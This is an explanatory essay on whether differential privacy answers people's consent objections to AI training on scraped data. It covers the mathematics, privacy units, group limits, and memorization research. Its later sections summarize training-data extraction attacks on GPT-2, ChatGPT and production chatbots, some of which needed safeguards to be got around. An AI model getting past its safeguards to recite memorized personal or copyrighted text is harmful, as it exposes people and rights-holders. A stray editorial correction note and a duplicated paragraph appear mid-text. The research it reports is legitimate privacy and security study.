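# Does differential privacy answer the consent objection to AI training data?

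## What people object to, and what differential privacy offers

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one record, or any one person, can change the result of a computation on people's data. Statistical agencies use it to publish figures about populations, and AI developers can use it to train models. Some people object to the use of their writing or personal details as training data. If a model trained with DP would be nearly the same without their data, do they still have a complaint about how that data was used?

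The question arises because of how developers get their data. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of text, with small adjustments to their internal numbers as they go. Most of that text comes from scraping, in which programs automatically visit web pages and copy their contents. Loakman and Lin (2026) point out in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* that popular collections such as Common Crawl and RedPajama consist largely of public web text, and that most large-scale training is done with little regard for the licences of the original works. Exceptions include the Olmo models, which learn from a curated collection.

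Developers rarely ask permission. Web-scale datasets contain the writing of a vast number of people, many of them untraceable, and Loakman and Lin say that finding licences and contacting rights-holders is often slow and expensive. A company that waited for permission could also fall behind rivals in countries with looser copyright law. King and Meinhardt (2024), in *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era*, describe considerable pressure on companies to build massive datasets to stay competitive. The law does not always require consent either. Under European data protection rules, consent is one of six grounds for processing personal data, and the looser ground of "legitimate interest" lets a company argue that its business needs the data. Developers also train on what people type into chatbots, where asking would be easy. Even there, according to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025),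 an analysis of leading developers' privacy policies, they exclude business customers' data from training by default but not the public's.

Most people seem to dislike companies training AI on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. When Loakman and Lin asked 212 members of the public whether companies should be free to do this, 90% were against and 4% in favour. Among 76 people who research or build AI, 64% were against and 31% in favour. The respondents came through university email lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, so the percentages can't be generalised to any whole country. They also don't show exactly what the people who said no were objecting to.

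### Three objections

A harm-based objection is that training on my data may make me worse off, for instance by leaking it. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre*, describes a man named Fernando who received at least eight calls or messages between August and October from customers of cosmetic clinics and online pharmacies, because Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT had mistakenly given them his number. A chatbot can do this because it memorized the number in training, found it in a live web search, or made up digits that happen to belong to someone. The cause in Fernando's case is unclear, and a guarantee about training can only help with memorization. But language models do memorize some personal data. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2021 attack that recovered individual training examples, including names and phone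 numbers, from a language model.

Suppose a blogger who wants no part in AI training adds a robots.txt file, a short text file used to ask scrapers to stay away. A developer scrapes her blog anyway. The resulting model never quotes her, nobody mistakes its prose for hers, and she loses no readers. She still objects, because she said no. This is the consent objection, the complaint that someone used my data without my permission, whether or not I am worse off. In practice, she has little power to enforce her refusal. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, describe robots.txt as not legally binding, and note that scraping gives most people no notice and therefore no chance to refuse. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) explains that developers generally cannot delete data from a model that has already learned from it, so withdrawing permission after training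 cannot stop the model from reproducing what it learned.

The collective objection is that a group is harmed or overruled by what a model learns from its members together. Pistilli and Trevelin recount a well-known story about the American retailer Target. Its algorithm identified pregnant customers from purchases such as unscented products, vitamins and cotton balls, and the company sent them advertisements for baby goods. A father complained that his teenage daughter was getting these advertisements, then found out that she was pregnant. The daughter's purchases triggered the prediction, but the algorithm had learned the pattern from other women's purchases. The pattern would still have been there if any one of those women had withheld her data.

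A group can also be overruled without obvious injury to anyone. Suppose the members of a patients' forum vote against letting an AI company use their discussions, but a few dozen of them hand over their copies of the threads anyway, including what other people wrote. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* raises the same problem for group chats, where legal consent treats something several people made as one person's property. King and Meinhardt go further, arguing that mass data collection harms society in ways that individuals cannot address by exercising their data rights.

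### The guarantee in words

DP grew out of a statistical problem that has nothing to do with permission. An agency wants to publish accurate facts about a population without revealing anything about the individuals in it. Removing names is not enough. Nissim, Steinke and colleagues (2018) recount in *Differential Privacy* how, in the late 1990s, the researcher Latanya Sweeney matched "anonymized" Massachusetts hospital records to public voter lists by birth date, sex and ZIP code. Publishing only totals is not enough either. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2013) give the example of a medical database that reports how many people in it have the sickle cell trait and how many people not named X have it. Each total covers many people, but subtracting one from the other shows whether Mr. X has the trait.

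Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed a definition in 2006 that rules out both attacks. An algorithm is differentially private if its output is almost equally likely whether or not any one unit of data was in the input. The guarantee is a property of the algorithm, so nobody can tell whether it holds just by looking at a published number or a finished model. Dwork and Roth call differential privacy "a definition, not an algorithm", and many algorithms satisfy it. The standard one for neural networks is DP-SGD, which limits each example's effect on an update and adds random noise. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Pillutla, 2026) calls differential privacy the de facto paradigm for provably reducing privacy risks in language models.

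Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, observes in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that people usually think of lost privacy as lost control over who has access to information, where it flows or how others use it. She and her co-inventors set out to solve a problem that remains even when all of those are solved: accurate statistics can themselves reveal private information about individuals.

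The promise of differential privacy is usually phrased for someone who has already agreed to share their data. Dwork and Roth write it as a pledge from the data holder to the data subject, "You will not be affected, adversely or otherwise", by allowing the use of your data in a study. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, likewise promise about the same outcome whether or not you "contribute" your data. They wrote that draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which replaced it with a final version in 2025. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a privacy research group, objected to the verb in its comments on the draft, because companies sell, rent and trade personal information and people do not always contribute it intentionally. The mathematics works the same way for data that a person gave and data that a scraper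 took. It compares a result that includes the data with one that leaves it out, and this comparison is possible even for people who never had the chance to opt out.

### The guarantee in symbols

Let M be a randomized algorithm, such as a training procedure. Let D and D′ be neighbouring datasets, meaning that they are identical except that one of them contains one more unit of data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

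P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

When M trains a language model, its output is the model, and S can be any set of models, such as all those that recite Fernando's number when a user asks for a clinic. Under the inequality, adding a document with his number to the training data can raise the probability of getting such a model only by a factor of e^ε, plus δ. Because D and D′ can swap places, the inequality limits decreases in the same way. It holds for every S, so nobody has to foresee the particular harm. *Intro to Differential Privacy, Properties, Randomized Response* (Ligett, 2016) includes the theorem that further processing of the model without the original data cannot weaken this protection.

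The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. When ε is 0, the data makes no difference to the output, and the algorithm can learn nothing from anyone. For small values, e^ε is close to 1 + ε, so an ε of 0.1 allows a change of about 10%. Suppose an unwelcome event would have a 1% chance of happening without your data. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, your data can raise that chance to at most about 1.1%. With ε = 1, the ceiling is 2.7%. With ε = 8, e^ε is nearly 3,000, and the guarantee no longer rules out a chance close to 100%. The real effect may be far smaller, but only the ceiling is proven. Lower values of ε generally require more noise, which makes the results less accurate.

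The failure term δ (delta) allows for outcomes that break the e^ε limit. *Differential Privacy Deployment Facts*, a sample label for DP systems, describes δ as the probability of a privacy failure and gives a typical range of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸. Whether that is small depends on how many people are in the data. An algorithm that picks ten people at random from a database of a million and publishes their full records satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 10⁻⁵, because each person's risk is only one in 100,000. Yet it exposes ten people every time it runs. A useful δ is therefore well below one divided by the number of people in the data.

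### A worked example: randomized response

Randomized response, the simplest differentially private procedure, is older than the definition of differential privacy. Stanley Warner devised it in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects. In the version that Dwork and Roth analyse, and that Ligett uses for teaching, a researcher asks whether you have done something disreputable in the past week. You flip a coin out of the researcher's sight. If it lands tails, you answer truthfully. If it lands heads, you flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

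If the truth is yes, you say "yes" with probability 1/2 (the first coin came up tails) plus 1/4 (both came up heads), or 3/4. If the truth is no, you say "yes" only when both coins come up heads, which has probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3. It is also 3 for the answer "no", with the roles reversed. So e^ε = 3, which gives ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1, and δ = 0.

A snoop who hears your answer does learn something. If the snoop thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance you had done it, hearing "yes" should raise that to about 43%. That is still well short of knowing, and you can always say that you answered "yes" because of how the coins landed.

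The researcher can still estimate how many people have done the thing. If a fraction p of the population has done it, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. Suppose 3,500 of 10,000 people say "yes". Then 0.35 = 1/4 + p/2, so the estimate of p is 20%. Its standard error is about one percentage point, compared with 0.4 points if everyone had told the truth, so the privacy protection more than doubles the error. If any one respondent gave the opposite answer, the estimate would change by 0.02 percentage points.

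Two features of the survey do not carry over to most AI training. First, respondents in randomized response flip the coins themselves, so nobody else ever holds their true answers. Nissim and colleagues call this the local model of DP. In the curator model, a central party holds the raw data and adds the noise, as a developer does when it scrapes text and then trains with DP-SGD. Second, respondents know they are in a survey and can refuse to take part. But ε does not depend on that freedom, and would still be ln 3 if the researcher had forced everyone to take part.

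### The privacy unit

The definition applies to datasets that differ in one unit, and the system's designer has to decide what a unit is. This privacy unit may be a text sequence, a document, or everything one person contributed. In NIST's *event-level privacy*, for example, the unit is a single event, such as one transaction. The label in *Differential Privacy Deployment Facts* uses the "user-day", which covers what one person contributes in one day.

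The choice of unit can matter more than ε. Suppose the researcher asks you the same question on ten different days, and you flip fresh coins each time. ε is still ln 3 if the unit is the user-day, but if the unit is the person, the losses add up and ε is 10 ln 3, or about 11. Ten "yes" answers in a row are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, times as likely from someone who did the thing as from someone who did not, so the coins no longer give you much deniability. Near and Darais warn that two guarantees with identical ε and δ are not comparable if their units differ.

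Text makes the choice harder. One person's writing may run across hundreds of pages on different sites, under several names, and *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of the field by *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025)

*(Correction: the unfinished paragraph just above, beginning "Text makes the choice harder", contains a drafting error. Delete it and this note; the paragraph below replaces it.)*

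Text makes the choice harder. One person's writing may be spread across hundreds of pages on different sites, under several names. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, lists users' multiple contributions and the links between their texts among the complications in privacy accounting for language models. Other people also write about us, and a guarantee for everything Fernando wrote would not cover a directory page where somebody else had listed his number.

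### What an adequate answer would have to do

Someone with a harm-based objection needs to know that training on their data hardly changes their chance of being harmed. A guarantee with small ε and δ would establish that, if its unit of privacy covered all the text that could harm them, including text written by others. The developer would also have to secure the scraped archive. Near and Darais stress that differential privacy does not protect data during collection and storage, and that a breach of the raw data would completely undo the guarantee.

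Developers could answer the blogger with the robots.txt file by doing as she asked and leaving out the work of people who refuse. Alternatively, a defender of DP could try to show that nobody needs her permission for a use that leaves almost no trace of her in the result. That argument depends on what permission is for, which philosophers dispute. If consent matters only as a protection against harm, a strong enough bound on harm might replace it. But if it also gives people authority over what is theirs, the defender has to explain why they lose that authority when the effect is small.

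For the collective objection, the relevant comparison is between a model trained on the group's data and a model trained on none of it. An adequate answer would limit what the model reveals about the group, compensate its members for what they lose, or give them a way to decide together. Differential privacy does limit the privacy loss for groups, but the limit weakens as the group grows. Ligett includes the theorem that an algorithm with privacy loss ε for one person, and δ = 0, has a loss of at most kε for k people. If ε is 0.01, one person's data can change the probability of any output by at most about 1%, but for a community of 1,000 people the limit is an ε of 10, which allows a change by a factor of about 22,000.

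## What the mathematics promises each person

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a standard under which nobody could learn anything about a person from a statistical database that they could not have learned without it. *Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2006) showed that no useful database can meet this standard. Suppose that Terry Gross keeps her height secret, but a snoop knows that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. Once somebody publishes that average, the snoop can work out Gross's height. This is true even if Gross isn't in the database, so she could not have prevented it by keeping her own data out.

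Dwork responded by changing the comparison. Dalenius had compared what people can learn about you with and without the published statistics. DP compares published statistics that include your data with published statistics that leave it out. Nissim and Wood (2018), in *Is privacy privacy?*, describe DP as guaranteeing every individual that the consequences for her would be similar whether or not anyone used her information. Nissim and colleagues call the imaginary analysis that leaves out a participant named John "John's opt-out scenario".

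### The case for DP as an answer to refusal

This opt-out comparison gives a defender of DP a serious reply to the blogger with the robots.txt file. Her refusal alone could at most have got her a model trained without her posts. If the developer trains with DP, using a small ε and treating all her posts as one unit, anything the model might do is about as likely as it would have been if the developer had respected her file. *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) extends this to harm of any sort, to any set of people, so it also covers a blogger who refused for the sake of her readers. A bad disclosure can still happen, as it did to Terry Gross, but the blogger's data would not be the cause, and she could not have avoided the disclosure "through any action or inaction", as Dwork's 2006 paper puts it.

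DP also has some advantages over a real opt-out. It covers people who never heard about the scraping or don't know how to write a robots.txt file. It also doesn't require anyone to come forward. Nissim and colleagues point out that opting out can itself harm people's privacy by drawing attention to them. For example, a patient who asks a clinic to remove her from its HIV statistics suggests to the clerk that she may have HIV.

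Differential privacy protects everyone at once, which exact opt-outs cannot do. To give John exactly his opt-out scenario, an analyst has to drop his data. Doing the same for everyone else would leave no data to analyze. Differential privacy avoids this by allowing a small deviation, limited by ε, from each person's opt-out scenario.

So the blogger, like everyone else, gets nearly everything that refusing could have got her. To answer the consent objection, the defender still needs the philosophical premise that someone who is no worse off has no complaint. The mathematical part of the argument also has limits.

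### The smoker's premium

Dwork explains what the promise leaves out with a story about a smoker named Mary. A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurer raises her premium. The insurer would have done this whether or not Mary was in the study, because the researchers would have reached the same conclusion from the other participants. Dwork therefore attributes the harm to the finding rather than to Mary's participation. DP aims to prevent only harms from participation. The finding may also help Mary, who joins a programme to quit smoking.

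Dwork and Roth accept that the insurer of a smoker in this position knows more about him than before. They don't count this as a privacy leak, because the effect on him is the same whether or not he took part. Nissim and Wood distinguish information *about* a person from information *specific to* a person, which nobody could infer without using that person's data. Mary's raised risk of cancer is about her but not specific to her.

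Drawing the line here is reasonable if the aim is to make research possible. A rule against learning anything about Mary would forbid the study, even if she took no part in it. But where to draw the line is a choice about what counts as privacy, and Nissim and Wood note that people can read some privacy regulations as protecting information that is not specific to anyone.

Nissim and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a life insurance example. Gertrude is 65 and has a $100,000 policy. Her insurer thinks she has a 1% chance of dying in the next year and charges her $1,000. Then a study finds that coffee drinkers have more strokes. Gertrude drinks coffee, so the insurer raises its estimate to 2% and her premium to $2,000, even though she was not in the study.

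Now suppose Gertrude had been in the study, and her tests had shown a 50% chance of a fatal stroke within the year. If the researchers released the full data, her premium could rise above $50,000. If they released only a differentially private summary with ε = 0.01, her participation could raise the insurer's estimate from 2% to at most 2.02%, which would cost her at most $20. DP removes nearly all of the $48,000 or more that she could lose by taking part, but not the $1,000 that she loses because other people took part.

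Gertrude also gets to decide whether to join, and the calculation is meant to let her weigh the value of the research against a worst-case cost of $20. Later in the example, the researchers want to use her data again for a paper on acid reflux, with an additional ε of 0.02. They have to ask her, because she agreed only to research on heart disease. Under DP, the privacy losses add up to 0.03, so if her premium would otherwise have been $3,000, taking part in both studies can add at most $90.

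In this example, the bound helps someone decide whether to consent. A developer who scrapes first and cites ε afterwards uses the same arithmetic but hasn't given Gertrude the chance to refuse.

### How much a snoop can learn

Sometimes the sensitive fact is that a person is in the data. Nissim and Wood give the example of an employer who learns that a job candidate took part in a study of treatments for substance abuse. The employer can guess at the candidate's history without seeing the record.

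Desfontaines, in the PhD thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, works out how much such a snoop could learn from a differentially private result. The calculation assumes the best-informed snoop possible, who already knows every record except the target's and wants to know whether the target is in the data. Let p be the probability that the snoop gives to this beforehand, so that the odds are p to 1 − p. The snoop then sees the output O. By Bayes' rule,

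odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P[M(D with the target) = O] / P[M(D without the target) = O].

For pure DP, meaning DP with δ = 0, the definition limits exactly this last fraction. It must lie between e^−ε and e^ε, so no output can multiply the odds by more than e^ε. Turning the odds back into a probability gives a ceiling of

e^ε p / (1 + (e^ε − 1)p).

With ε = 2, a snoop's odds that a person's record was in the training data can rise by a factor of at most e^ε, or about 7.4. A snoop who starts at 1% has odds of 1 to 99, which can rise to at most 7.4 to 99, a probability of 6.9%. A snoop who starts at 50% can reach at most 88%. With ε = 0.1, the same two snoops can reach at most 1.1% and 52.5%.

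| ε | Odds rise at most | Ceiling from 1% | Ceiling from 10% | Ceiling from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1-fold | 1.1% | 10.9% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7-fold | 2.7% | 23.2% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.4-fold | 6.9% | 45.1% | 88.1% |
| 5 | 148-fold | 60.0% | 94.3% | 99.3% |

How well ε = 2 protects you depends on how likely the snoop already thought it was that you were in the data. A snoop who thought it very unlikely will still think it unlikely, but one who was unsure may end up fairly confident. As a rule of thumb, Nissim and colleagues recommend an ε between about 1/1000 and 1. Google reports an ε of 2 for VaultGemma, a language model it trained with DP, but that guarantee applies to each sequence of text rather than each person.

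The same limits apply to anyone who examines the model, including the person whose data is in question. Suppose the blogger thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer trained on her posts against her wishes. If ε is 0.1 for all her posts together, no test of the model could raise her estimate above 52.5% or lower it below 47.5%, even if she knew everything else in the training data. The stronger the guarantee, the less she can learn from the model about whether the developer respected her refusal. She would do better to look at the developer's records. She could also join other people who refused and test for all their writing together, because a group can leave a much larger trace than one person.

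### Ten units instead of one

The privacy loss for k units together can be as much as kε. With ε = 2 and ten units, the probability of an outcome can change by a factor of up to e^20, or about 485 million. An outcome with a chance of one in 485 million without those ten units could be close to certain with them and the algorithm would still satisfy the definition, so the guarantee gives the ten units together practically no protection.

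But e^20 is a worst case, not a measured leak. The ten units might have almost no effect on the model. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) note in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that researchers often estimate the true leakage from DP algorithms to be smaller than they can prove. Relying on those estimates, however, means giving up the proven guarantee, which is the main reason to prefer DP to methods that merely seem to work.

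Losses add up in the same way when one unit goes into several models. If ten developers scrape the same page and each trains a separate model with ε = 2, the total loss for that page can reach 20. Each developer can truthfully report a loss of 2, and no single developer controls the total. Dwork calls the choice of ε "a social question", complicated by the way losses accumulate across different analyses and databases over a lifetime.

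The weakness for groups is deliberate. People compile statistics to learn about large groups, so Dwork, in a 2006 paper, expected the bounds to "disintegrate" as groups grow. Nissim and colleagues estimate that DP gives a meaningful guarantee to groups of up to about 1/ε people, and almost none to groups of 10/ε or more. With ε = 0.1, those are groups of 10 and 100. With ε = 2, even a group of five gets almost no guarantee.

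This limit affects the US Census Bureau, which has a duty to protect businesses as well as individuals. Nissim and Wood cite research showing that differential privacy for individuals does not necessarily protect a business. An analyst might learn very little about any one employee and still estimate precisely how many people the company employs.

### Refusing alone and refusing together

It is easy to hear "this holds for everyone at once" as a promise to everyone together. Let D be the full dataset and let R be all the people in it who refused. What DP guarantees is that, for each person i in R,

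M(D) is close to M(D without i).

What the people in R asked for, taken together, was M(D without R). The guarantee does not imply that M(D) is close to that.

Suppose Mary's study includes 2,000 smokers, of whom 300 have cancer. The researchers publish the number 300 after adding random noise that typically shifts it by about 10, which gives an ε of 0.1. Suppose also that all 2,000 smokers had refused and the researchers used their data anyway. They could truthfully tell each smoker that the published number is about what it would have been without her, because leaving her out would change the count by at most one. But if they had left out all 2,000, the published number would have been zero plus noise, and the chance of noise alone producing 290 or more is about one in eight trillion. The researchers would have had no finding about smokers to publish, and the study would have given Mary's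 insurer no reason to charge her more.

Each person's opt-out scenario includes everybody else's data. John's includes Gertrude's and Gertrude's includes John's, even if both of them said no. Nissim and colleagues argue that John cannot expect better protection than his own opt-out scenario would give him, because he cannot prevent others from taking part. This argument is convincing when the others are willing, but much less so when they have also refused and are in the data only because the developer ignored them.

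A developer also usually sets one rule for its scraper, either to obey robots.txt files or to ignore them, rather than deciding blogger by blogger. The rule applies to every site that has such a file, so it should be judged against a dataset that leaves out everyone who refused. Nissim and colleagues make a related point in a footnote, warning that DP should not generally be expected to produce the same outcomes as an opt-out policy.

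The two models might turn out nearly the same if the people who refuse write much like the people who don't. A developer would have to train both to find out. Even if the models differ, the difference may not harm anyone. But when a learned pattern does harm a group, as with Target's pregnant customers, the guarantee to each member can still hold in full.

### Why text is a hard case

The examples so far have mostly assumed that one unit holds everything about one person. That assumption holds for a medical table in which each row is a patient, but Brown and colleagues argue that it rarely holds for language.

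The first difficulty is that one person's writing fills many records. Small records are convenient because training algorithms already process text in short pieces. But protecting each sentence separately hides very little, except perhaps a password that appears nowhere else. Brown and colleagues think protecting all of a user's data together is much more appropriate, and they read the original definition that way too.

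The difference is large for the blogger. If a sequence holds about 750 words, ten sequences hold about 7,500 words, or perhaps a dozen posts. Under a guarantee of ε = 2 for each sequence, the proven limit for those posts together is the factor of 485 million.

Desfontaines explains the standard remedy with a customer feedback form. A company wants to publish the number of suggestions it received, and each customer can send up to five. If the company adds only enough noise to hide one suggestion, a customer who sent five has a privacy loss of 5ε. To bring this back to ε, the company has to treat all of a customer's suggestions as one record and add five times as much noise. An AI developer could similarly limit how many passages it takes from each author and add noise to match. But unlike the company, a developer with billions of scraped pages often can't tell which of them came from the same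 person.

People write about each other, so even a perfect list of authors would not identify everyone whose information a text reveals. Brown and colleagues imagine that Alice texts Bob about her divorce. Bob replies with a question about custody of her children and later tells Charlie about the divorce. If a developer deletes everything Alice wrote, Bob's messages still reveal her divorce, and deleting the whole conversation between Alice and Bob still leaves Bob's messages to Charlie.

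They also found a real case in the emails of the American company Enron, which researchers use as a dataset. An employee had sent his wife's social security number to a colleague to arrange insurance. His wife did not work at Enron and had not written the email, so she was in the same position as Fernando with the directory page.

Brown and colleagues conclude that DP can protect privacy only "to the extent that withholding one user's data from the dataset can". This is a problem for the defender's reply to the blogger that DP gives her nearly everything refusing could. Refusing would have achieved nothing for the Enron employee's wife, and a model close to the one she would get by opting out may still contain her number.

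Secrets that many people share are harder still to protect. More than 300 journalists worked on the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about shell companies, for over a year before they published. If a developer had trained on their emails with ε = 0.01 for each journalist, the limit for 300 of them together would be e^3, or a factor of about 20. With ε = 2, it would be e^600, a number with 261 digits. The guarantee weakens as more people discuss a secret, but the journalists' sources needed protection however many reporters knew their names.

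A developer could in principle make each secret a unit, so that removing every passage that mentions it would barely change the model. Somebody would then have to decide which information is sensitive and find all those passages, including Bob's question about custody. DP was attractive partly because nobody had to make that decision.

Brown and colleagues think DP suits data such as search histories, where a person's secrets are confined to what that person typed, and they accept that an individual user is better off if a developer trains a given model with DP than without it. They doubt that asking for permission would solve the problem. Even experts only partly understand the risks of memorization, so users can hardly give informed consent to them. Everyone who holds a piece of private information would also have to agree to release it, so Bob cannot consent on Alice's behalf to the use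 of messages about her divorce. Brown and colleagues recommend instead that developers train language models on text that people explicitly produced for public use.

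## Experiments on what models memorize

DP sets an upper bound on what a model can reveal about any one unit of its training data. In extraction experiments, researchers try to recover passages of training data from a finished model, and whatever they recover is a lower bound on what the model reveals. Almost all of these experiments use models trained without DP, so they show the size of the problem that DP is supposed to solve.

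### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that large language models memorize more of their training text than many researchers had assumed. Those researchers expected a model that had memorized its training text to predict it much better than text it had never seen, and large language models show hardly any such gap. Carlini and colleagues studied GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages. They had it write 600,000 samples, picked out 1,800 that looked memorized, and confirmed with OpenAI's help that 604 contained passages copied word for word from the training data.

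Of the 604 memorized examples, 46 contained the names of people who were not in the news. Another 32 contained contact details, half for businesses and half for private individuals. In one case the researchers recovered a person's name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. These details were already online as contact information for a software project. Carlini and colleagues still count the recovery as a privacy violation, since a chatbot might give the phone number to someone who had asked about something else.

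GPT-2 could memorize and reproduce text that appeared in only one training document, such as the usernames of six people in an online chat. Repetition within a document still made a large difference. One document listed links to Reddit discussions, some of them repeatedly. Of the links tested, the full-sized GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), reproduced all that occurred 33 times or more and none that occurred 17 times or fewer. The smallest version reproduced only the link that occurred 359 times, and only with extra hints.

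Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, tested ChatGPT, which seemed to have memorized almost nothing until they found a way to make it stop behaving like a chatbot. They then recovered more than 10,000 different passages of training data, the longest over 4,000 characters, for about $200 in fees. OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so they counted a passage only if at least 50 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) in a row matched text in a nine-terabyte collection they had assembled from the web. Of 15,000 outputs they examined, 16.9% contained memorized personal information. That rate comes from a model under attack, so it is weak evidence about ordinary conversations.

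The researchers also found that a test can easily miss memorization, because training ChatGPT to be a good assistant had mostly hidden what it had memorized. They gave ChatGPT the beginning of each of the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered and checked whether it would produce the last 50 tokens. It reproduced them exactly in only 3.5% of cases, although it had already produced every one of these passages under attack. A related OpenAI model with less training as a conversational assistant completed 75% of them.

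### Whole books

Developers who test for memorization usually report an average over random passages, which is not much use to a novelist who wants to know about her own novel. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) therefore tested 200 books for memorization, one at a time, in 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each step they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorized if that probability was at least 0.1%.

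A model has almost no chance of producing 50 particular tokens by luck, so reaching even this threshold suggests memorization. To check this, the researchers tested Meta's Llama models on books published after the models were trained. In one such novel, no passage reached a probability of one in a quadrillion, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books on which Meta had trained it. Yet it had memorized essentially all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel. About 91% of the *Harry Potter* novel was in passages the model would reproduce at least once in a hundred tries, and 43% was in passages it would reproduce at least half the time. Less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*,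 by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over the use of his books, was in passages the model would reproduce at least once in a hundred tries.

Chatbots that companies sell to the public have safeguards against reciting copyrighted text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and measured how much of the rest it would produce. They counted only long stretches that matched the original almost word for word, with at least 100 matching words in each. These are their results for the first *Harry Potter* novel:

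| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to get around safeguards? | Cost of generating the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table doesn't rank the models by risk. They chose mostly books that Llama was known to have memorized, yet most of their attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. From all four models, they recovered nothing of *The Duchess War*, a romance novel, or of a novel published in July 2025, which they included as a control because it was too recent for the models to have seen. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface by the end of November 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

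Tests that require an exact match also miss some copying. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that a model had no measurable chance of reproducing exactly, but an 86% chance of reproducing with at most five small edits. A reader would hardly notice such edits, and a phone number with different spacing can still be used to call the same person.

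### How much fits in a model

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can produce a passage without having memorized it. For example, a model may add two numbers correctly even if that sum was not in its training data. They count as memorization only the information a model holds about its particular training data beyond what it could infer from general patterns. To measure how much a model can memorize, they trained small models on random strings. These have no patterns, so any information a model holds about them must be memorized. The models could hold about 3.6 bits per parameter, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

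The number of bits a model can memorize per parameter depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar experiment with random labels that gave about 0.8 bits, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range in earlier studies at 2 to 4. At any of these figures, a model's capacity is tiny next to its training data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or about two bits for every thousand tokens. When they trained models on real text, memorization of individual passages fell once the data exceeded the model's capacity, and the models relied more on general patterns.

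This supports the developers' usual defence that a model is not a copy of its training data, but it is weak reassurance for any particular person. At the same rate, a model the size of Llama 3.1 70B would have about 31 gigabytes of capacity, enough for more than 100,000 books the length of *The Great Gatsby*. The estimate comes from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, so it may not carry over exactly, but the larger model would clearly have room for *1984* and a great many phone numbers. A model's capacity limits how much it can memorize in total but, unlike DP, does not limit the effect of each unit.

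### A test on a privately trained model

Google trained VaultGemma with DP on the same mixture of data as its Gemma 2 models, so it gives the best view so far of how DP affects memorization. *VaultGemma* (2025), by Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues at Google, reports a test on about a million passages from across the training data. The researchers gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and compared its next 50 with the original. They called a passage exactly memorized if every token matched, and approximately memorized if the two differed by no more than 10%. All the Gemma models that Google had trained without DP had memorized some passages, but the researchers detected no memorization of either kind in VaultGemma.

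Differential privacy is the most likely reason that VaultGemma memorizes less than other Gemma models. VaultGemma uses the older Gemma 2 methods, so it doesn't have the design and training changes that reduced memorization in newer Gemma models. Its fairly weak performance probably isn't the reason either, since GPT-2 does about as well on standard benchmarks and memorized plenty of its training data. Size probably explains part of the difference from the largest Gemma models, since bigger models memorize more.

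The model may have memorized some passages even though the test found none in a million. If the true rate were three in a million, a random sample of that size would still contain no memorized passages about one time in twenty. The training data contains 13 trillion tokens, or 130 billion passages of 100 tokens each, so that rate would mean about 390,000 memorized passages.

For text that appears only once, the theorem closes this gap with a more precise bound than any experiment could establish. Suppose a nine-digit phone number appears in a single training sequence, and a model trained without that sequence would have a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing it. VaultGemma's guarantee, with ε = 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, keeps the chance that the model answers a given prompt with that number below about 7.5 in a billion.

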